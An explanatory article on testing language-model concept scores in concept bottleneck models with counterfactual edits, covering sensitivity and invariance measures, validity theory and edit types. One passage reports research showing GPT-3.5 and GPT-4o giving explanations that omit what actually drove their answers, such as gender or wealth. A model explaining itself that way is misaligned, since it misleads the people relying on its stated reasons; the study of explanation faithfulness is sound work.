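# Testing language-model concept scores with counterfactual text edits

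## Concept scores produced by language models

A concept score is a number or label for whether, or how strongly, a text expresses a named concept, such as "praises the food" or "complains about the service". Language models now produce many of these scores, and a language model together with its fixed instructions is called the scorer. The scores often feed a simpler model that decides, for example, how many stars a review deserves or whether a patient is likely to return to hospital. People like this arrangement because they can read the scores, but using them this way means assuming that a score called "complains about the service" depends on complaints about the service. One way to test that assumption is to make a counterfactual edit, which changes a single concept in the text and leaves everything else the same, and then score the text again.

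*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) presents a collection of restaurant reviews with hand-written edits of them. A toy example from the paper is the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." It expresses three concepts: praise of the food, praise of the decor and a complaint about the service.

### From text to concepts to label

A concept bottleneck model first uses a function g to turn the input x into a list of concept scores, c = g(x). A second function f then predicts the final label from those scores alone, y = f(c). For the lobster review, x is the sentence, c is (1, 1, 1) if the scorer finds all three concepts, and y might be a star rating. If f is linear, the rating is a starting value plus a weight for each concept found, and the weight on the service complaint is how many stars the rating drops for a rude waiter. Because f has no access to the text,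 the review can affect the rating only through those three scores, and any mistake in them can affect the rating too.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design and applied it to images. One model scored knee x-rays on ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then used the scores to grade the severity of arthritis. Another scored photographs of birds on 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and then used the scores to identify which of 200 species each bird belonged to. Predicting from the concept scores alone had little effect on error. On x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly smaller error than an ordinary network (0.418 compared with 0.441). On birds, the best one misclassified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

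A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction from concept scores, so people can inspect those scores and change them. A radiologist who realises that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can change that score and see what the model would then predict. When Koh and colleagues simulated corrections of this kind, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) also prefers such models for medicine and other high-stakes work because people can audit and correct the concepts. But a correction makes sense only if the score measures what its name suggests. If a score named "complaint about service" actually measures the general mood of the review, setting it to zero is an arbitrary change.

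### How a text gets its scores

The original bottleneck models learned from examples that people had labelled concept by concept, which is slow and expensive. For text, a language model can replace the labellers by answering one question per concept. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, did this with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and called the result a Text Bottleneck Model. GPT-4 first proposed the concepts, at most 30 per dataset, from examples that the current bottleneck model got wrong. Each concept came with a description, a question, the permitted answers, a guide to choosing among them and a rule for converting the answer to a number. A positive answer became +1 and a negative one −1. "Uncertain" and "not applicable" both became 0, so a review that never mentions the service got the same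 score as one with mixed remarks about it. GPT-4 also had to quote the snippets that supported its answer. A linear or logistic regression then predicted the text's overall rating or label from the concept scores.

*CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) let a clinician write the questions. A radiologist supplied queries such as "Does this patient have a normal cardiac silhouette?", and Flan-T5, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, answered them from the text of the reports. The score could be either a plain yes or no, or a probability, calculated as the weight the model gave to "yes" divided by its combined weight on "yes" and "no". Using plain answers instead of probabilities lowered the final model's AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by between 0.023 and 0.088. McInerney and colleagues attribute the difference to the probabilities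 usefully reflecting the model's uncertainty. Another possibility, which Feng and colleagues raise about graded scores in general, is that the scores include information unrelated to the concept. Asked whether a bird has a gray breast, a person who sees a blue one answers 0, while a graded scorer may give 0.2 for the blue breast or for a gray head. The extra 0.2 helps the final prediction even though it doesn't indicate a gray breast.

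Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, took the one-question-per-concept method furthest. Their system, QA-Emb, represented a passage by a language model's answers to as many as 674 yes/no questions about it, and used those answers to predict brain scans of people listening to podcasts. Because every question needed its own call to the language model, they also trained one small model to give all 674 answers in a single pass. The small model matched the original answers 88.5% of the time, yet the average correlation between predicted and measured brain responses fell only from 0.114 to 0.111, presumably because each prediction pools many questions and many snippets of text. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that any particular concept score is right.

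Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, calculated that labelling 560,000 texts on 476 concepts would take about 267 million calls to a language model, so they used ChatGPT only to list concepts for each class of text. They scored the texts with a sentence-embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a vector. The score of a concept was the dot product of its vector with the text's vector. They then trained a layer to predict these scores, so that it could score new texts without querying another language model. Scoring the largest datasets with embeddings took about 1.6 hours, whereas a language model took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 texts.

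Similarity is a crude measure, so Sun and colleagues added a correction. They kept a target's value only if it was positive and the concept was on the list for the text's own class, and set all other targets to zero. This raised final accuracy by 3.5% on average, but it also made the concept scores depend on the final label. If the dataset counts the lobster review as positive and "rude staff" is on the list for negative reviews, the training target for "rude staff" is zero even if the review describes a rude waiter.

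Later systems differ in whether they use a large language model to score concepts. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) get their concept labels from a small language model, without human labels or annotation by a large model. Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, predict from text–concept similarity alone. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), on hate speech and replies to it, still uses a large model to score concepts but restricts them to simple adjectives, which people can check easily. According to *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), most of these designs use a fixed or machine-proposed list of concepts, or a single concept stage near the output.

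*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs labelled a training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens with a vocabulary of 33,732 labels. A language model, Mistral Small, wrote free-form tags for 44 million short chunks of text. The team clustered and merged these tags into a library of concepts, then trained a much smaller annotator to assign the concepts to the whole corpus. The resulting labels mark a concept as present or leave it unmarked. To check them, the team had a language model rate how strongly each assigned concept was present, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the concept is absent, even if the text "merely uses related vocabulary". Scores of 2 and above pass, although a 2 means only a tangential connection or a surface-level mention.

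That instruction addresses a real risk, since a review can mention waiters and tables often without complaining about anyone. But the pass mark is exactly the point on the scale that separates a surface mention from mere vocabulary, and the annotator's labels averaged 2.94 on held-out text. The judge was also the same Mistral model that had written the original tags, so its ratings and the tags may share the same errors. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher on small samples from the earlier stages. The judge rated only the concepts that the annotator had assigned, so its ratings could not reveal any that the annotator had missed.

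### What agreement with reference labels leaves open

Researchers usually check a scorer by comparing its scores with people's. Ludan and colleagues had crowd workers answer the same concept questions as GPT-4. On restaurant reviews, the median correlation across concepts between human and GPT-4 scores was 0.814, and the answers matched exactly 89.3% of the time. On fake news, the figures were lower, at 0.317 and 54.9%, largely because of concepts like "Fact Checking", where GPT-4 answered that a text could be fact-checked although the model had no outside source to consult.

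Low agreement between concept scores and reference labels shows that something needs attention, though the fault may lie in the labels. McInerney and colleagues compared some of their scores with hospital diagnosis codes, which are known to be noisy, and agreement was much better where a radiologist had labelled the reports directly. High agreement is harder to interpret, and the bird photographs are an extreme case. Because the attribute labels were unreliable, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. A network that recognised the species and ignored the wings could then match all 112 labels. Their bottleneck models had a concept error of about 3%, but this is weak evidence that the wing-colour score depends on the wings. They warn in a footnote that a model relying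 on spurious correlations can have high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

Reviews have a milder form of the same problem, because restaurants with good food also tend to have good service. *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022) reports an average correlation of 71.8% between the aspect ratings in a large set of beer reviews. In hotel reviews, the average was 63.0%, and the most strongly correlated pair of aspects reached 86.5%. *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012) found the aspects of a review so strongly correlated that its model includes a separate term for how likely two ratings are to occur together.

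Some invented numbers show what this does to an accuracy check. Take 100 reviews, each with a verdict on both food and service:

| | Good service | Bad service |
|---|---|---|
| Good food | 50 | 10 |
| Bad food | 10 | 30 |

The correlation between the two verdicts is 0.58, a little below the hotel average. A scorer that responds only to overall tone calls food and service both good or both bad. It gets both right in the 80 reviews where they agree and one of the two right in the other 20, so 180 of its 200 scores are correct, or 90%. A careful scorer that makes one mistake in every ten answers also gets 90%. Collecting more reviews of the same kind would not distinguish the two scorers.

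A real scorer can usually answer "not mentioned", so one that relied only on a review's overall tone would fail whenever the review didn't mention the service. With a small change, the scorer could avoid this by first checking whether the topic comes up, then basing its verdict on the overall tone. Abraham and colleagues give the lobster review four stars out of five. The modified scorer would detect the mention of the waiter and the favourable tone but miss the complaint, and one such error would barely affect an average.

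*LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation* (2026) had a language model predict fans' overall ratings of an experience from what they wrote about it. The predictions correlated at 0.82 with the fans' overall ratings and at 0.52 with their ratings of the staff, which the model was not asked to predict. The fans' own overall ratings correlated only slightly more strongly with their staff ratings, at 0.57. A score that reflects overall tone could therefore be mislabelled "quality of staff" and still show respectable agreement with staff ratings.

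Looking only at reviews where food and service diverge would expose the tone shortcut, but only because someone had already thought of that shortcut. Mixed reviews may also differ from the others in other ways, such as length or how often they contain the word "but". Similarly, in work on images, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested bottleneck models that had learned their concepts from vision-language models. Their paper, *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, reports that accurate concepts were not reliably good by other measures. One of their requirements is that changing the input to alter one concept should not change the predictions for the others.

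Editing a text can directly test whether a score tracks its concept. Deleting the complaint about the waiter from a restaurant review leaves "Excellent lobster and decor." The score for the service complaint should drop to zero, while the scores for the lobster and the decor should stay the same. Roughly speaking, a score that behaves this way tracks its concept. The edit also raises the overall rating from four stars to five, which helps expose a scorer that relies on the review's general tone. Such a scorer would have missed the service complaint in the original review, so its score for the complaint would not drop, and if its scores are graded, its score for the lobster may well rise.

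## What it means for a score to track its concept

A score tracks its concept if it changes whenever an edit changes the correct answer and stays the same whenever an edit does not. For example, replacing "Excellent lobster" with "Superb lobster" in the lobster review should not affect the score for the service complaint. A test needs both kinds of edit because a scorer can pass on either kind alone without using the concept.

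### Sensitivity and invariance

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a number for each of these two conditions. The paper studies language-model judges, which are language models that grade texts, on the task of deciding whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The definitions work equally well for concept scores.

Let J(x) be the score that a scorer gives to a text x, and let A(x) be the correct score. An edit T turns x into a new text, T(x). If A(T(x)) differs from A(x), T is a target edit. If they are equal, T is a control edit. Sensitivity, R, and invariance, S, are then:

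R = Pr[J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)], where T is a target edit

S = Pr[J(T(x)) = J(x)], where T is a control edit

In practice, R and S are proportions. If deleting the service complaint changes the score in 30 of 40 reviews, R is 0.75. If rewording the praise of the food leaves the service score unchanged in 38 of 40, S is 0.95. Chen and colleagues average within each text before averaging across texts, so that texts allowing many edits don't dominate the result. Both numbers depend on the choice of texts and edits, and mean little unless the tester reports that choice.

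Whether an edit is a target edit or a control edit depends on the concept. Deleting the complaint about the waiter is a target edit for the service score and a control edit for the lobster score. Making a sentence more formal is a target edit if the concept is tone, but a control edit if the concept is how far a claim goes beyond its evidence. The size of an edit doesn't determine which kind it is. Changing "some" to "all" can make a claim go beyond its evidence, while a completely rewritten paragraph may make the same claims as before. Chen and colleagues at first mistakenly listed adding a hedge, such as "may", as a control edit, then removed it because a hedge changes how strongly a sentence makes its claim.

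Sorting the edits requires deciding the correct score before and after each one. If a language model decides, the test may show only that two models agree, so Chen and colleagues had people decide.

R counts any change in the score, even one in the wrong direction. Suppose a scorer always gives the wrong answer about whether a text contains a complaint. Its score changes after every target edit and stays the same after every control edit, so S and R are both 1. With yes/no scores, the tester can catch this scorer just by checking its answers on the unedited texts. With graded scores, the tester also has to state in advance whether each target edit should raise or lower the score.

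### Why S and R stay separate

Chen and colleagues prove that for any two values s and r between 0 and 1, some scorer has S = s and R = r. One such scorer repeats the original text's score with probability s on each text from a control edit, and changes the score with probability r on each text from a target edit. The two rules apply to separate sets of texts, so the choice of s does not limit r.

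This scorer is artificial, since it has to know which kind of edit produced each text. But the proof shows that no amount of evidence about invariance can guarantee sensitivity, though the two may still be related among real scorers. Chen and colleagues also predict that common remedies for unreliable judges, such as voting over several answers, will raise S without raising R, but they have not yet tested this.

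A second proposition concerns two useless scorers. One gives the same score to every text. Its score never changes, so S = 1 and R = 0. The other changes its score after any edit at all, so S = 0 and R = 1. Here are those two beside three others, all giving yes/no scores:

| Scorer | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no complaint" | 1 | 0 |
| Changes its answer after any edit | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin for each text | 0.5 | 0.5 |
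| Always gives the wrong answer | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the correct answer | 1 | 1 |

In the first three rows, S and R add up to 1. This happens whenever the score changes equally often after control edits and target edits. If the score changes after a share q of each kind of edit, then R = q and S = 1 − q. A sum above 1 means that the score changes more often after target edits than after control edits.

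The constant scorer and the one that reacts to everything both average 0.5 across S and R, so the average does not distinguish them. Any other formula that treats S and R symmetrically has the same problem. However, a plain average with a pass mark above 0.5 rejects both of these useless scorers, and so does the harmonic mean, 2SR/(S + R), which is 0 for each. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that no single number can distinguish a valid judge from a broken one is therefore too strong.

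A symmetric summary of S and R hides which kind of fault a judge has. The seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, so they missed most of the real changes. A judge with those two values swapped would have the same average and harmonic mean, but it would react to most edits that should make no difference. Someone repairing a scorer needs to know which of these problems it has. Chen and colleagues therefore never report R without S, and they treat R as uninterpretable if S falls below a minimum set in advance.

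### Comparing scorers at the same S

Many scorers can trade S for R. Suppose a scorer grades the strength of a service complaint from 0 to 10, and the tester counts any grade at or above some cut as "complaint". These invented grades are for four reviews that each contain a complaint:

| Review | Original | Complaint deleted | Praise of food reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 7 |
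| C | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 4 |

With the cut at 4, all four originals count as complaints. Deleting the complaint changes the verdict for A and B only, so R = 0.5. Rewording the praise changes no verdicts, so S = 1. Moving the cut to 5 gives S = 0.75 and R = 0.75, and moving it to 6 gives S = 0.5 and R = 1. Plotting these pairs gives a curve similar to an ROC curve, which shows the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms in a medical test.

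Comparing two scorers by R alone, each at its own cut, can favour the worse one. Chen and colleagues prove this with two invented curves. On the first, S = 1 − R everywhere, and on the second, S is slightly higher at every value of R, say by 0.05. If the first scorer's cut gives R = 0.9 and S = 0.1, and the second's gives R = 0.1 and S = 0.95, the first looks nine times as sensitive. But a scorer with S = 1 − R is no better than chance, and the second scorer could also reach R = 0.9 with a higher S. The fair comparison is to choose a cut for each scorer that keeps S above the same minimum, 0.90 in their study, and then compare R.

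This works even for a commercial model whose internal probabilities are hidden, because the tester can ask for a grade and apply the cut afterwards. But the grading scale then becomes part of what is being tested. If a model uses only a few of the available grades, the tester has only a few cuts to choose from, and the judges in Chen and colleagues' study had between two and nine usable cuts.

Cutting also discards information. With the cut at 4, review D's fall from 6 to 5 counts as no change, although it would affect the prediction of a bottleneck that uses the raw grades. Counting every movement in the raw grade treats even small shifts as changes, so in the example R would be 1 but S would be only 0.25. For graded scores, it is therefore worth reporting both how far the score moved and how often it crossed the cut.

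### Validity as causation

The idea behind R is older than language models. In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a psychological test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this view, an intelligence test is valid only if intelligence exists and differences in it produce differences in the scores.

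The definition counters the habit of judging a test by what it correlates with. Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, makes the same argument at greater length and gives the example of a thunderstorm. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning would probably correlate perfectly, because both depend on the strength of the discharge and its distance from the observer. But measuring the thunder does not measure the lightning. Similarly, height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. Food and service scores in restaurant reviews pose the same problem.

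Correlation can also understate how well a score tracks its concept. If a metre stick measures rods that are all the same length, its readings have no correlation with length, because length doesn't vary, even though the stick works perfectly well. Similarly, a perfect scorer of complaints about service would show no correlation on a set of reviews that all complain about the service. Deleting the complaints from copies of those reviews creates the missing variation, and because the tester made the change deliberately, a systematic response in the score is evidence of causation.

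Tracking is stricter than this definition in one respect. Borsboom treats validity as all or nothing, and bias and unreliability as separate defects, so a scorer that responds to both service complaints and exclamation marks could be a valid but poor measure. Read literally, the causal condition even admits the scorer that changes its answer after any edit, because changing the complaint changes the text, which changes the score. S excludes this scorer by checking that edits which leave the complaint alone do not change the score.

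The definition also requires that the attribute exist, which is an easier condition to meet for texts than for minds. Readers can usually point to the words that make up a complaint. If they can't agree on whether an edit changed the concept, the concept may be too vague to have a correct score, in which case R and S are undefined. For this reason, Chen and colleagues excluded any type of edit on which their annotators agreed less than 75% of the time, instead of reporting it with a wide margin of error.

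The main rival view treats validity as a matter of interpretation. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes it as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. On this view, validity is a property of the score's meaning, not of the test, and judging it includes judging the social consequences of using the score. A service-complaint score might be valid for spotting restaurants that need a visit but not for deciding which waiter to dismiss. Borsboom replies that this describes validation, the work of finding out whether a test is valid, and that validity is the simpler fact this work tries to establish.

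Edit tests are relevant on either side of this disagreement. Messick names two main threats to validity, which roughly match low R and low S. The first is a measure that is too narrow, such as a service-complaint score that responds to rude waiters but not to slow ones. The second is a measure that also picks up irrelevant things, such as a test of subject knowledge that partly measures reading because its prose is difficult. Messick also ranks responses to experimental manipulation among the more illuminating kinds of evidence. But S and R cover only part of what Messick asks for, because a score can track complaints perfectly and still be a bad reason to dismiss someone.

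### Properties that are easy to mistake for tracking

*Agreement with human labels.* MT-Bench includes people's votes on which of two chatbot answers is better. Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on surface features of the answers, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. The best classifier predicted 67.4% of the votes, compared with 50% for guessing. It had some access to content, since strings of up to five characters can capture some short words, and people may really prefer answers of a certain length. Still, a judge could agree with many of these votes without assessing the quality of the answers.

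Agreement still has some value. *MAWILE* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing language-model judges, reports that more accurate judges were often better at detecting meaningful damage to a text, but not necessarily better at ignoring irrelevant edits.

A scorer is repeatable if it gives the same text the same score each time. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) had Qwen3.5, a large open model, score submissions to a European Commission consultation on regulating AI. It scored each submission five times for concern about safety, concern about rights and support for explainability. The five runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations above 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement). But in the 348 cases where the submitter had also answered a survey on these topics, the model's scores correlated with the survey answers at only 0.03 to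 0.18.

This is good evidence that repeatability does not make a text score a substitute for a survey answer, but weaker evidence that the model failed to track anything in the text. The prompt asked whether the text talked about safety risks, whereas the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. A business association may write at length about risks that it rates as minor in a survey. Its text would then support a high score even if that score were false of the association. The term "evidential validity" captures this distinction between what a text supports and what is true of the respondent.

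Repeatability limits what an edit test can show. Suppose a yes/no scorer gives its less usual answer 10% of the time, at random. Two scorings of the same unedited text will then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Even if the edits had no effect on the scorer, S would be only 0.82 after control edits, and R would be 0.18 after target edits. Testers therefore need to measure this repeat-scoring noise before they interpret a low S or a small R.

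Robustness to paraphrase can mean that scores stay stable when the instructions are reworded or when the text is reworded. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports an experiment on the instructions. Restructuring the clauses of an annotation prompt without changing its intended meaning shifted the results by between 8 and 28 percentage points relative to other wordings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by about 3 points, which was not statistically significant. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats stability under such rewording as a form of invariance that judges must have to replace human evaluators.

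S concerns changes to the text. The instructions are part of the scorer, so rewording them produces a different scorer, whose S and R may also differ. Rewording the text without changing the concept is a control edit, and a scorer that gives the same score afterward has passed part of the test for S. The scorer that always answers "no complaint" passes whether the text or the instructions are reworded.

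*Accuracy on contrast sets.* A contrast set is a small group of texts that closely resemble an original but usually have a different correct label. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts write contrast sets for ten datasets. In one film review, the edits change a "promising" premise to a "perfect" one, "copious" gags to "hilarious" ones, and a failure to connect with the audience to a deep connection, so the label changes from negative to positive. Models did up to 25% worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues also propose a stricter measure, contrast consistency, which counts a set as correct only if the model labels every text in it correctly.

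Contrast consistency identifies two of the bad scorers in the table above. The constant scorer cannot be right both before and after the label changes, and the scorer that is always wrong has a contrast consistency of 0. But the measure can miss a scorer that labels the originals correctly and then changes its answer after any edit. If there are only two labels and every edit reverses the correct one, this scorer has perfect contrast consistency but an S of 0. Contrast sets of this kind lack the control edits that would reveal the problem. The film review edit also changes the premise, the jokes and the emotional effect together. This is fine for testing an overall label, but it would not show which of three concept scores had responded to which change.

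Gardner and colleagues distinguish their contrast sets from adversarial examples, which change a text so that the model's answer changes but the correct answer does not. Adversarial examples therefore reveal failures of S. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can reveal a faulty model but cannot confirm a good one, because nobody can write every text that resembles the original. The same limit applies to any set of counterfactual edits.

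Chen and colleagues credit the pair of conditions to CheckList, a 2020 method for behavioural testing of language software by Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues. It includes invariance tests, in which the output should stay the same, and directional expectation tests, in which it should change in a particular direction. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) applied both conditions to language-model evaluators, using some edits that should lower a score and others that should leave it alone, although Chen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, earlier evaluations of judges had measured only invariance. The evaluators in the 2024 paper handled most of the harmless edits well but often missed errors that should have lowered the score.

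*Faithfulness of explanations.* A language model's explanation of its answer is faithful if it names what influenced the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested this with concept edits. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

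The full method starts with a second language model, GPT-4o, which lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question to replace or remove one of them. The model under test then answers each version 50 times. The causal effect of a concept C on the answer to question x is

CE(x, C) = the average, over the edited versions x′, of D(P(answer | x′) ‖ P(answer | x))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is 0 when they are identical. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation, across concepts, between the size of a concept's effect and how often the explanations present it as an influence. Because each question has only a few concepts, they use a statistical model that pools information across questions.

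In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping with a bake sale, and GPT-4o had to say which of them was "generally incompetent". It almost always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, and never mentioned their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the question left out their wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training taught it to avoid such judgements when a question mentions social identity, and that this was hidden in its explanations. Over 30 questions about social bias, faithfulness was 0.56 for GPT-4o, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.75 for GPT-3.5. On 30 medical questions it was 0.34, 0.30 and 0.50. The margins of error were wide, and all three models are now old.

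Matton and colleagues make edits like those in a tracking test, but they measure whether a concept in the text influences the model's final answer and compare that influence with the model's explanation. They don't need to know whether the influence is right. A tracking test checks whether the score for the edited concept responds correctly, and it requires no explanation from the model. A scorer that judges service complaints by a review's overall tone, and gives the tone as its reason, is faithful but doesn't track complaints. Another scorer might respond correctly to every complaint added or deleted but quote the wrong sentence as its evidence.

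## Removing, adding, reversing and negating a concept in a text

Deleting the rude waiter is only one way to change how the lobster review treats the service. An editor could also write in a friendly waiter, or deny that the waiter was rude. The correct scores differ between these versions, and the tester has to settle them before running the scorer. These are the main kinds of edit, with the correct answers to three questions about the service:

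| Edit | Text | Mentions service | Complains about service | Praises service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. | yes | yes | no |
| Removal | Excellent lobster and decor. | no | no | no |
| Reversal | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. | yes | no | yes |
| Negation | Excellent lobster and decor, and the waiter was not rude. | yes | no | no |
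| Addition of noise | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter, and noisy. | yes | yes | no |
| Clauses swapped | Rude waiter, but excellent lobster and decor. | yes | yes | no |

The removal, reversal and addition edits take their wording from an example by Abraham and colleagues, which has no negation or clause swap. Adding the noise complaint is a control edit for all three service scores, but a target edit for "complains about noise", whose score should change from no to yes. Swapping the clauses is a control edit for every concept in the review.

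English tends to put the weightier point after "but", so the swapped version may read as slightly more favourable, which would make it a poor control edit for the overall rating. The swap still works for the service complaint, since the waiter is exactly as rude as before. In Chen and colleagues' study of scientific claims, a majority of three annotators judged that this kind of reordering had left the claim unchanged in 22 of 23 cases. The language-model judges still changed their verdicts after 8.4% of these edits, compared with 2.9% after changes to the formatting.

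### Absent, denied and opposite

The removal, the reversal and the negation each change the correct answer to "does the review complain about the service?" from yes to no. Pooling the results for all three can therefore hide a fault specific to one type of edit. A scorer that only looks for the word "rude" responds correctly to the removal and the reversal but not to the negation. With equal numbers of each edit, its pooled sensitivity would be 0.67, which doesn't show that it fails on every negation.

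The other two questions in the table distinguish the cases. If the text doesn't mention the service, the answers are no, no and no. If it denies a complaint, they are yes, no and no, and if it expresses the opposite, they are yes, no and yes. For a review with mixed remarks about the staff, all three answers are yes.

A single scale often has too few values to distinguish these edits. The Text Bottleneck Model, for example, gives 0 both to mixed remarks and to texts that don't mention the concept. On its scale a removal should give 0 and a reversal +1, but a reasonable person could give a denial either score. The labels in CEBaB are positive, negative and unknown, where "unknown" means that the text doesn't express the aspect. A middling remark therefore has no obvious label. When one reviewer called the food "average", three of the five people who labelled the text for food chose negative,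 one chose positive and one chose unknown.

Even a scale with finer grades needs a separate answer for "not mentioned". On a scale from 0 to 10 for how good the service was, a friendly waiter might deserve an 8 and a waiter who was not rude a 5 or a 6, but no number is correct for a review that never mentions the service. If scorers must give a number anyway, one may give 0 and another 5, and the tester has no grounds for calling either wrong.

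"Not rude" is also weaker than "friendly", and most negated words are similarly weaker than the opposite word. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) told a language model to add or remove negations in Amazon reviews without changing the strength of the opinion. Two other language models then reviewed a sample of the edits that had passed an automatic check. Each judged 6 or 7 of the 25 added negations to be faulty, mostly because a negated antonym was weaker than the original word, as when "one-of-a-kind" became "not ordinary". Replacing "not good" with "bad" can make the opinion stronger. An editor who wants the opposite of a concept should therefore use an antonym, and use "not" only to test denial.

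### Implied evidence

Some reviews convey a concept without naming it. Almost any reader would take "We sat for forty minutes before anyone took our order" as a complaint about the service, though it contains no word for service or displeasure. To remove the complaint, an editor has to remove the fact about the wait.

Readers disagree more about weaker hints. Asked to make the ambiance of one CEBaB review negative, an editor wrote "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" Three of the five labellers called the ambiance negative and two called it unknown. The version meant to hide the ambiance read "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", which three called unknown, one negative and one positive. The majority label therefore changes from negative to unknown, as intended. But a scorer that labels both texts "unknown" agrees with two of the five labellers on the first text, so it seems harsh to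 count this as a failure to track the concept.

The scorer's instructions can settle some of these cases by stating whether general dislike of a visit counts as dislike of the ambiance. For the rest, the tester can use the share of labellers who marked the concept as present as the correct score. The correct score for the ambiance complaint then goes from 0.6 to 0.2, so the scorer's output should drop only modestly. The tester can also report results separately for the texts on which all labellers agreed. Chen and colleagues repeated their main comparison on the 217 edits where all three annotators gave the same answer, to check that the result didn't depend on the disputed ones.

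### Evidence in several places

Another CEBaB text opens by calling the food "disgusting", then praises the staff, and ends with homemade bread "which was foul". If an editor deletes only the opening, the review still contains a complaint about the food. The correct yes/no answer hasn't changed, so the edit is a control edit, though it looks like a target edit. A tester who doesn't notice this will penalize a scorer for a correct score. The version of this text with the food hidden keeps only the sentence about the staff.

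Instructions for editors can guard against this. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) has a language model rewrite questions about social bias. The prompt tells the model to "edit only the clause (or clauses) that state" the concept, and to look again if it can't find anything to change. The form for checking edits also needs to accept more than one passage. Chen and colleagues asked annotators to quote the exact words that made a claim too strong. Some edits had changed two separate places, but the form accepted only one continuous passage, so its validation rule rejected correct labels until they allowed several.

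Repeated evidence allows an extra test of graded scores. Deleting the mention of disgusting food but keeping the mention of foul bread should lower the scored strength of the complaint or leave it unchanged, and deleting both should bring it to zero. If the score rises after the first deletion, it has moved in the wrong direction, an error that a yes/no score would not reveal.

Sometimes one phrase applies to two concepts. A reviewer complained of flavourless pasta and a 45-minute wait, then summed up with "Very poor, indeed." The editor who changed the review to praise the food kept the summary, which now seems to describe the wait. This was probably right, because deleting it would also have softened the complaint about the service.

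### When one concept entails another

A complaint about a rude waiter is also a complaint about the service, and therefore a mention of the service. If a bottleneck scores all three concepts, deleting the complaint should change all three scores, so the tester has to list the two broader concepts as further targets and not count their changes as errors. To test whether the scorer distinguishes rudeness from bad service in general, an editor can replace "rude" with "slow", which removes the rudeness but keeps the complaint about service. The reverse edit is impossible because a text can't complain about a rude waiter without complaining about the service.

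Concepts may also occur together without either entailing the other. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, prompted language models to rewrite texts to measure how a concept affects a classifier's prediction. They use a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, to decide what to hold fixed. A confounder influences both the edited concept and the outcome, and the rewrite must leave it unchanged. A mediator is a concept through which the edited concept has part of its effect. The rewrite may change mediators if the aim is to measure the total effect, but must hold them fixed if the aim is to measure the direct effect.

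In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) let a change to one concept alter the concepts that depend on it. One of their three datasets contains invented personal statements by job applicants. In its causal graph, gender affects an applicant's quality only through things like education and work experience. To change the gender, they recompute every concept that depends on it, then have GPT-4o write a new statement from the same template and personal details. The new statement may therefore describe a different education as well as a different gender.

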